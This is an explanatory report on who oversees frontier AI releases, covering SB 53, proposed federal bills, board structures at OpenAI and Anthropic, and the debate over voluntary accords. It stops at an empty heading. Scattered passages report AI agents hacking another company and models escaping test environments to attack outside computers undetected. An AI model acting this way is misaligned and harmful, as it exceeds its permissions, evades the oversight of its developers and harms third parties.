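# Self-Regulation by Frontier AI Companies, External Regulation and the Case for a Federal AI Agency

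## What is the difference between self-regulation and external regulation of AI companies?

A frontier AI company, or frontier developer, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Before each release, the company has to decide whether the new model is safe enough, and the debate over regulation is largely about who else gets a say in that decision. Under self-regulation, companies write, apply and enforce their own safety rules, alone or jointly, and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Under external regulation, a public body sets or enforces legally binding rules. Under enforced self-regulation, which lies between the two, the law requires a company to write its own safety rules and lets a public body penalise it for breaking them.

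Laws need a more precise definition of a frontier model than "most capable". California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

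A safety mistake at a frontier AI company can hurt people who never bought anything from it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) links the incident to a run of new bills in Congress. SB 53 is aimed at much larger "catastrophic" risks, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, for instance because a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. Economists call this sort of harm an externality, because strangers bear part of the risk of a release while the company collects the revenue. These strangers also can't easily check the risk themselves. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, argued in AP's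 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

### From a company policy to a licence

Arrangements range from self-regulation to external regulation, and they differ in who writes the rules, who checks compliance, who can punish violations, and whether the check happens before or after release.

The range from self-regulation to external regulation starts with a single company's policy. Even if the company publishes the policy and intends to follow it, the company can amend it, and no outsider can enforce it. A joint pledge, such as the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, adds publicity and some pressure from the other signatories, but no penalty for breaking it.

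Under enforced self-regulation, a term that the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite introduced in 1982, companies still write their own rules, but breaking them has legal consequences. SB 53, for example, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety policy. Because the developer must comply with the policy, breaking a promise in it violates state law. Closer to full external regulation, the government writes the standard itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft federal bill of this type, the SAFE AI Act, which would require models to meet government-set safety standards.

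Licensing is the form of external regulation furthest from self-regulation. A company needs a regulator's permission to begin or continue an activity, and the regulator can later withdraw that permission. Governments already license new medicines and nuclear power stations. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing regime for AI under an independent oversight body, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

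Where a rule falls on the spectrum between self-regulation and external regulation is a poor guide to how strict it is. A vague government standard may constrain a company less than a demanding policy that the company wrote itself and the state can enforce. A licensing requirement adds only paperwork if the agency approves every applicant.

### The tools

Most of these arrangements use the same few tools. One is the safety framework, a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company defines a threshold (say, that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon), tests each new model against it, and promises particular protections if the model crosses it. Those might be filters on the model's answers, a release to fewer customers, no release at all, or tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters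 that make up a trained model. SB 53 also requires frameworks to cover models that a company uses only internally, since a model can do damage before any customer sees it.

An audit checks whether a company's safety controls work, rather than testing its models. Internal auditors work for the company but separately from the people who build and release its models, while external auditors work for an outside organisation. Internal auditors usually see more, but their careers depend on the company. External auditors have less to lose by objecting, although the company often pays them too. The White House accord includes both kinds of audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Who reads the findings also matters. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's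 AI task force, has suggested that outside auditors could report to corporate boards while officials remain able to verify compliance.

Incident reporting is a duty to tell a public body when something goes wrong, and its value depends on what counts as "wrong". SB 53 mostly covers harm that has already happened, and gives the developer 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. A federal bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran would cover more. Developers would also have to report dangerous capabilities within seven days of discovering them, even if no one had been harmed, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

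Liability lets injured people sue a company after the harm occurs, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. Kupor pointed to existing product-liability law as one such check on AI developers. Its limits are that a claimant has to prove the model caused the injury, and that a large enough catastrophe could cost more than any company owns. The SAFE AI Act draft would help some claimants by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

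### Boards, shareholders and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors has the highest formal authority over a launch. In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, who approve major decisions and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. Boards delegate much of their detailed work to small committees of directors, such as those for audit or pay. A board safety committee reviews safety decisions, but it can only advise unless the board has given it the power to delay a release.

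Directors owe the corporation and its shareholders a duty of care (to inform themselves and decide attentively) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests ahead of their own). Under Delaware law, where many large American companies incorporate, judges rarely second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, on proper information and without a conflict of interest. This deference protects a board that postpones a profitable model launch for safety, since it can reasonably judge that a disaster would ruin the company, but it also protects a board that sees the same test results and goes ahead. A member of the public whom the model later injures may have a claim against the company, but can't sue the directors for breaching their duties to shareholders.

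A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is the company through which OpenAI runs its business. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. This gives directors more legal protection if they choose safety over revenue, because a shareholder can't complain merely that they weighed something besides money. The duty gives outsiders little power, because only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Those shareholders must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

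### Where a federal regulator gets its powers

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it by statute. The statute specifies the activity to regulate, the goal, and the tools. The agency usually fills in the detail through rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposed rule, invites public comment, responds to significant objections, and issues a final rule, which binds companies much as a statute does. Companies can challenge the rule in court, and judges will strike it down if it goes beyond the statute or lacks a reasoned basis. All of this often takes more than a year. Hashim and colleagues name delay as the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act, most of whose measures would not take effect for 18 months.

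To enforce its rules, an agency needs investigative powers, such as the power to demand documents and testimony or inspect premises. It also needs penalties, which range from fines to orders to stop an activity. Some agencies impose penalties themselves, subject to appeal, and others have to ask a court to impose them.

Congress can place these powers in an office inside a department or in an independent commission. The head of an office answers to a cabinet secretary and, through the secretary, to the president. Congress designed commissions to be more independent of the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, has five members with seven-year terms, and its founding statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three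 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that this restriction was unconstitutional. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) notes that the Court left room for protecting an agency that exercises no executive power, but an AI regulator that licensed models and fined companies would hardly fit that description. The Federal Reserve's position remains unsettled. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the Court let one of its governors, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her case continues. A new AI commission could still have several members, staggered terms and decisions by vote, but the president could probably remove its members at will.

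### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

Suppose that two weeks before a company plans to release a finished model, its testers find that the model can carry out a cyberattack on an electricity grid with almost no human help. The company's safety framework forbids releasing such a model without certain safeguards, which aren't ready.

If only a company policy applies, the testers tell the head of safety, who tells the chief executive and perhaps a board committee. Nobody has to tell the government. The chief executive or the board can stop the launch, and so can the board's safety committee if it has that power. If they all let the launch go ahead, the company has broken a promise. Staff may resign or talk to journalists, customers may leave, and victims of any later attack may sue. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and that power might cover a published safety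 policy. However, a company that openly rewrites its policy on the 10th has a ready defence.

Under a joint voluntary pledge with an external auditor and a board review, more people learn of the result. The auditor may hear of it if its work falls within those two weeks, and the directors are more likely to. The auditor can object in writing, and the other signatories can complain. None of them can stop the launch, and if it goes ahead, the consequence is damage to the company's reputation.

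Under a law like SB 53, which enforces a company's own policy, the company would not have to tell California about the discovery on the 1st. The discovery is not in itself a reportable incident, because nobody has been harmed and the model has not deceived its developer. (Under Moran's bill, the Commerce Department would know by the 8th.) The company does have to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day of release, with redactions where it can justify them. An employee who sees managers ignoring the framework can alert the authorities with the whistleblower protections that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes. SB 53 gives no official the power to delay the launch, but launching in breach of the framework is a violation even if no attack follows, and the state can seek civil penalties. However, the company can rewrite its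 framework. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so a company that loosened its threshold on the 8th could apparently launch on the 15th and explain the change the following month, though a court might not accept this.

With a licensing agency, the company can't launch on the 15th, or on any other day, until the agency approves the model. Under the MONITOR Act, independent verification organisations would assess models, and they might find the capability before the company's own testers did. If they didn't, a well-drafted statute would require the company to disclose it. The agency could refuse approval, or limit the release to vetted customers until the safeguards were ready. A company that launched anyway would be breaking the law. The remaining danger is that the agency may miss the capability, approve the model under political pressure, or delay harmless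 models for months because refusing is safer for its officials.

### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal statute on frontier AI safety and no dedicated regulator for it. AP reported on 4 December that several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress, with no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

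The federal government has nonetheless forced a model offline. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, but did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, and Fable 5 stayed off worldwide for nineteen days. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the country has no clear, public process for restricting a privately developed model. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was calling the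 administration's still unpublished framework a "de facto" licensing system. The company in the example might therefore get a call from the Commerce Department before the 15th, but no AI statute sets out what evidence the officials would need or how the company could appeal.

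## How do the companies' internal oversight bodies work?

In the launch example, what happens before officials get involved depends on who inside the company learns of the test result, who can stop the launch, and who can dismiss the people who stop it. The main frontier developers differ widely on this. A charity oversees OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI leave the decision mostly to executives and staff committees, and publish much less about how they make it.

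### The three lines of defence

Banks and insurers divide up the control of risk using a standard model called the three lines of defence. The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, set it out in a 2013 position paper. Operating teams must manage the risks their work creates day to day. A separate risk function sets rules for those teams and challenges their judgements. Internal audit checks whether the whole arrangement works, and reports to the board of directors rather than to management.

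In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), the governance researcher Jonas Schuett explains how an AI company could use the three lines model. For the AI model that can attack an electricity grid, the researchers and engineers who built it would test it and fix what they could. A risk team outside their chain of command would ask whether the tests were hard enough, whether the result crossed a threshold in the safety framework, and whether the planned safeguards were adequate. Internal audit would later review the process. It might check whether, in the last ten launches, the testers had the final version of each model and the bad results reached the people who made the decision.

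Schuett expects three benefits: the company would find risks that no team had taken responsibility for, its existing safety practices would work better, and the board could oversee management more effectively. Better board oversight depends mostly on internal audit, because directors are part-time and nearly everything they know about a model comes from the executives who want to release it. Schuett's 2023 paper, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that an audit team could give the board its own view of the risks and whistleblowers a safe place to go. He thought such a team was an obvious first step for frontier developers, which did not seem to follow established practice in risk governance.

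The three-lines model has a mixed reputation in finance, where many banks had all three lines in place before the 2008 crisis. Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto, in a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, blamed risk staff who lacked the independence or expertise to object, and pay that rewarded risk-taking. Both problems could easily arise at an AI company, where the people who understand a new model best are usually the ones who built it. Auditing an AI company is also harder, because a bank's auditor can compare the bank's controls with detailed rules on capital and lending, but there is no agreed standard for an adequate test of a dangerous AI capability.

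### OpenAI: from the Safety Advisory Group to the foundation

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, describes how the company decides whether to release a model. In the April 2025 version, staff first test the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff from across the company, which judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. If it has, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. The group can recommend a release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards.

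OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, can reject the group's recommendation. He or his designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms and depend on the same executives for reappointment, which could discourage them from objecting. In the three lines model, the group serves as a risk function but has little independence from management.

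OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that sits above management. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024 as a committee of directors, including chief executive Sam Altman, that could only make recommendations to the full board. Later that year the company reorganised it without Altman and made Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. According to OpenAI, the new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its safety concerns. Kolter told AP, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that the committee's remit covers all the safety and security problems of widely used AI, not only existential ones.

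The committee's present powers come from the restructuring of October 2025. OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 it ran its business through a subsidiary that capped investors' profits. The restructuring turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and removed the cap, while the charity became the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation has too few shares to win an ordinary shareholder vote alone, so it controls the company through special voting rights.

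OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, its headquarters, to accept this plan, because they supervise charities and their assets. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection that listed conditions, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the restructuring, picks out three provisions as central:

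- The foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them.
- When the company's directors make safety and security decisions, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.
- The foundation oversees those decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and can halt a release.

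The second provision goes further than the balancing duty that directors of a public benefit corporation normally have. OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to consider shareholders' financial interests at all when they decide a question of safety. The provision's effect therefore depends heavily on what they classify as a question of safety. If the board treats a launch date as a commercial matter, for example, it can consider revenue.

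According to Jennings's statement, the committee belongs to the foundation rather than the company, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings as an observer and receives the same safety information as its directors. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

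So the committee could stop the launch in the grid example even if Altman, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's directors all wanted to go ahead, but it would have to hear about the test first. In OpenAI's 2024 description, company leadership briefs the committee on evaluations before major releases. The committee can also demand reports, but it needs to know what to ask for. The charity and the company are also less separate than they look on an organisation chart. When the restructuring closed, almost the same people sat on both boards. Jennings required the foundation to have at least two directors with no seat on the company's board within a year, and Kolter counts as one of them.

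The conditions come from agreements with two state attorneys general, and agreements are easier to change than statutes. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure got in the way of a stock market listing at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the terms.

### Anthropic: the trust and the founders

Anthropic similarly uses a special class of shares to give an outside body power over its board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which pays no dividends and serves mainly to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance and written by lawyers who worked on the design, explains that the number of directors the trust could elect was to grow in stages. Because it is a purpose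 trust, its trustees must serve the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, rather than particular people as in most trusts.

The Trust has five seats, and trustees serve one-year terms. Anthropic chose the first trustees in 2023. Since then, the existing trustees have selected new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as the company put it when Richard Fontaine joined. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees in late October 2026, with one seat empty: Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. All four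 are known mainly for work outside AI. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined, according to Anthropic. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that they no longer had a majority on 7 October. The Trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, with Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and the former White House official Chris Liddell. Common shareholders had elected the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and preferred shareholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. Because the chief executive could break a tie, Dario Amodei could decide any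 vote that divided the Trust's three directors from the shareholders' three. The Trust could restore its majority by filling its vacant seat.

Even with all its seats filled, the Trust has no direct say over a launch. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's share prospectus rules out any authority for the Trust over daily management or strategy. This is hard to reconcile with Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, which calls the Trust opaque and claims that it can stop company decisions. The trustees also can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They can advise the company's leaders and, if the leaders ignore the advice, replace their directors with new ones, who can overrule or dismiss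 the chief executive by majority vote. There might just be time for this in the two weeks of the launch example, but it's better suited to changing a company's direction over months.

The 2023 terms also give the Trust advance notice of certain key board actions. Its knowledge of particular models depends more on Anthropic's safety policy, discussed below.

#### Can shareholders abolish the Trust?

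In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained power. Anthropic included this override from the start because it considered the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the Trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. If, say, three large investors could together reach the threshold, the trustees would have to keep those three content.

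The rules governing Anthropic's Trust were still unclear in the autumn of 2026. Fortune reported in June, citing a paper that compared OpenAI and Anthropic, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. But loops found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation, which allows the Class T share to become an ordinary share only if the Trust agrees. The power must therefore be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

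#### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after an $81.3 billion offering, the largest so far, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors in a listed company can usually vote out directors when profits disappoint, but Anthropic designed its share structure to prevent this. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Trust kept its power to elect four of the seven directors, and the seven co-founders received a new class of shares, Class F, with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters.

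Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the securities regulator, applies that 50.1 per cent to the election of every director the Trust doesn't choose. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each, but can't outvote the founders however many it buys. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. Employees get Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few special matters.

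The founders hold their share through a jointly owned company and vote it as a bloc. If most of them can't agree, Lichtenberg explains, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms so that a hostile buyer can't replace it all at once, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

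Influence thus shifts mainly from outside investors to the founders. This helps with safety if the danger comes from impatient shareholders, but not if the founders want to launch too early. The founders also have money at stake. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. The trustees are the only people in the structure who have real power over the board but own no shares.

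The Trust's ability to resist the founders is disputed. thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them, and expects it to have real power only after enough founders have left. If he is right, the power to override the Trust has largely passed from investors to people who work at the company, and the Trust can check management only as long as management and staff accept it.

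The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some normal requirements. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that handles board nominations. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell. Both owe their seats to the Trust, which makes this committee the closest link between the trustees and decisions about particular models. It is unclear whether the two members can delay a release without the rest of the board.

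### The Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have day-to-day control over the company's releases. The officer's post was established under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and is held by a staff member who puts the policy into practice. In the versions in force during 2025, the officer approved decisions to train or release a model based on reports about its capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and the officer had to make the most important of these decisions together. Before going ahead with a model that had come close to a threshold, they had to share their decision and the evidence behind it with the board and the Trust.

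The officer also received reports from staff who thought the company was breaking its policy, and had to pass the serious ones to the board. The post has more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group because the officer gives approval rather than just recommendations.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is less independent than the title suggests. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, was already the company's chief science officer and is one of the seven co-founders who control the Class F share, so he helped run the research he was supposed to check. Schuett's model would give these jobs to different people. The argument for combining them is that a co-founder is much harder to ignore than a compliance manager and understands the models better.

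### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has two internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews research projects and releases against Google's published AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from future systems with human-level or greater abilities. Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind tests models for early signs of dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches a warning level, the company writes a response plan. A suitable governance body, such as either council or a compliance council in the wider Google group, then reviews and approves the plan.

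The words "such as" let Google choose which body reviews a given model, and the company publishes neither full membership lists nor voting rules. Executives lead both councils, which sit below the board of Google's parent, Alphabet. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's shareholder votes. The structure includes no Trust or foundation that could replace the directors against the founders' wishes.

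Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Microsoft's involvement might be a useful check, since it sells OpenAI's models inside its own products and its reputation suffers if they misbehave there, but it also earns money from their release. The companies have not published a charter for the board, and its role for the frontier models that Microsoft now trains itself is unclear. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 leaves the decision on those models to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. It also subjects their work to independent internal audit, which makes Microsoft the only one of the six companies to mention all three lines of defence in its safety framework.

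Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, leaves release decisions to senior leaders after a central review and names no standing committee. Meta's Oversight Board, which has outside members, rules on posts and accounts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads but has no power over AI releases. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the shareholder votes, so the board of directors could hardly insist for long on a delay he opposed.

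xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 in which it assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. In the terms of the three-lines model these are operating staff, who manage a risk as part of their job. The framework mentions no separate body that reviews their work, and no board safety committee for AI.

### Five questions about each body

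*How to design an AI ethics board*, a 2023 paper by Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier, divides the design of such bodies into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It doesn't recommend a single design, since a board that suits a research laboratory may not suit a company with billions of users. But a body meant to restrain management needs members whom management can't easily dismiss, information that management can't withhold, and the power to make binding decisions.

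The table compares the bodies on these points. "Undisclosed" marks questions that the companies' published policies and filings leave open.

| Body | Who appoints the members? | Who can remove them? | What must it be told? | Can it stop training or release? | Are its decisions published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Leadership, at least by not renewing one-year terms | Test results and reports on safeguards | No, it recommends | Partly, in reports that accompany new models |
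| OpenAI Safety and Security Committee | Foundation's board | Foundation's board | Briefings on major releases; the chair sees the safety information given to company directors | Release: yes. Training: no express power | Not routinely |
| Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Trustees, by not renewing one-year terms; other routes undisclosed | Notice of key board actions (2023 terms); some decisions to proceed with a model (2025 policy) | Not directly; it elects and removes most directors | Appointments only |
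| Anthropic safety and risk committee | Board | Board | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic Responsible Scaling Officer | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Capability and safeguard reports; staff reports of breaches | Yes, through approval of both (2025 policy) | Partly, in published safety reports |
| Google DeepMind councils | Company; procedure undisclosed | Undisclosed | Response plans for models that reach a warning level | They can approve plans; power to block a release undisclosed | Not routinely |
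| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | The two companies; procedure undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | It reviews releases; binding power undisclosed | Not routinely |
| Meta and xAI | No dedicated oversight body disclosed | – | – | Executives decide | – |

Only the foundation and the Trust are outside the chief executive's chain of command, and the public has no say in who serves on either. The foundation's directors and the Trust's trustees choose their own successors, and each group consists of people who were acceptable to the company at the start. A group that picks its own members can stay independent for decades, as some charitable foundations do, or slowly fill with friends of management.

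Oversight bodies more often have the power to stop a release than the power to stop training. That made sense when a model could do little harm before its release. Companies now give unreleased models work to do and access to computer systems, so harm can begin earlier. OpenAI's committee might claim authority over this internal use through its right to demand safeguards, but its express power to halt something concerns releases. At Anthropic, the officer's approval covered training as well.

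The oversight bodies are weakest in their access to information. A safety committee's right to halt a launch is no use if the committee first learns of a dangerous capability from a reassuring slide the day before. Internal audit would help because it doesn't depend on executives to report problems, but only Microsoft's framework gives it a clear role in checking frontier models.

The companies publish long safety reports with many new models, and these often give the final judgement about a threshold. But the companies don't normally publish votes, dissents or the launches that a body delayed. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a committee questioned management hard and was satisfied or asked nothing. As Not For Private Gain recounts, the public learned from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against Altman, rather than from a committee report, that OpenAI's committee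 had delayed some releases.

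## What are the arguments for and against leaving oversight to the companies?

The White House has largely chosen to leave AI oversight to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, and signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). It commits each company to safety controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from both the team and the auditor.

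Even the accord's supporters disagree about how far it goes. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Their disagreement draws on older arguments about who knows most, who can act fastest, what companies stand to lose, whether insiders can say no, and what China would do in the meantime.

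### Who knows most about a new model?

A developer sees a new model months before anyone else. Its staff know what went into the training, which tests the model failed and what they changed afterwards. A regulator has to get this information from the company or infer it from the finished model.

Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can't gather the scattered knowledge that good decisions require. Regulators often don't know enough to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be burdensome and still not work. Amodei thinks a detailed safety law in 2023 or 2024 would have run a high risk of this, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them. Sacks has admitted to the same gap in his own knowledge, writing to Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman, "I don't see what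 you see in the lab," in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026).

One argument against leaving oversight to the companies is that they know the most about their systems and also decide what everyone else finds out. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. The public learned of this only because *New York Times* reporters saw the messages, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, DT Next's reprint of their article. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them.

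Companies know better than regulators how they built their models, but they may know less than the argument assumes about what those models are doing. According to the same article, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside computers without the companies noticing. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models with their cooperation, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that agents now do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. Companies therefore rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

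The usual answer to the secrecy problem is for companies to publish their test results while keeping their experts and their freedom to choose safeguards. Anthropic backed transparency laws such as SB 53 partly because the evidence they produced could later support more precise rules. In his June essay, Amodei says that this evidence now exists, and he asks for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block a release. His position counts against the knowledge argument, since one of the best-informed people in the industry no longer thinks the industry's expertise justifies leaving the decision to it. His critics reply that the rules he wants would suit his company. The knowledge argument is still a good reason to let company staff design the tests and safeguards, but it doesn't justify keeping the results secret.

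### Speed, in both directions

A company can change a testing rule in an afternoon, while a law can take several years. Amodei argues that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a whole country of geniuses. In a later essay he therefore wanted companies to start agreeing on common standards without waiting for legislation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

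David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, sees the speed of AI development as a reason to worry more about the companies' freedom. He told the Los Angeles Times that companies now measure the time between model generations in weeks, and he called the accord "no substitute for hard law". A company can loosen its own rules as quickly as it can tighten them, and the temptation is greatest just before a launch, when the rules start to cost money. Senator Richard Blumenthal objected in similar terms to Trump's claim that the accord is "morally binding", telling the hearing that the companies could simply choose to stop being morally bound.

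Government can also act within days when officials already have the legal power to do so. Passing a statute takes years, but Congress had already passed the export-control law that the Commerce Department used to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June.

A law could also let a company strengthen a safeguard immediately but require it to announce any weakening in advance, such as 60 days ahead. (SB 53 requires an announcement only afterwards.) The company could still respond quickly in an emergency. But if it hastily adopted a rule that was too strict, it would have to keep it for those 60 days. Its lawyers might also advise it to promise less in the first place.

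### Do unsafe companies lose money?

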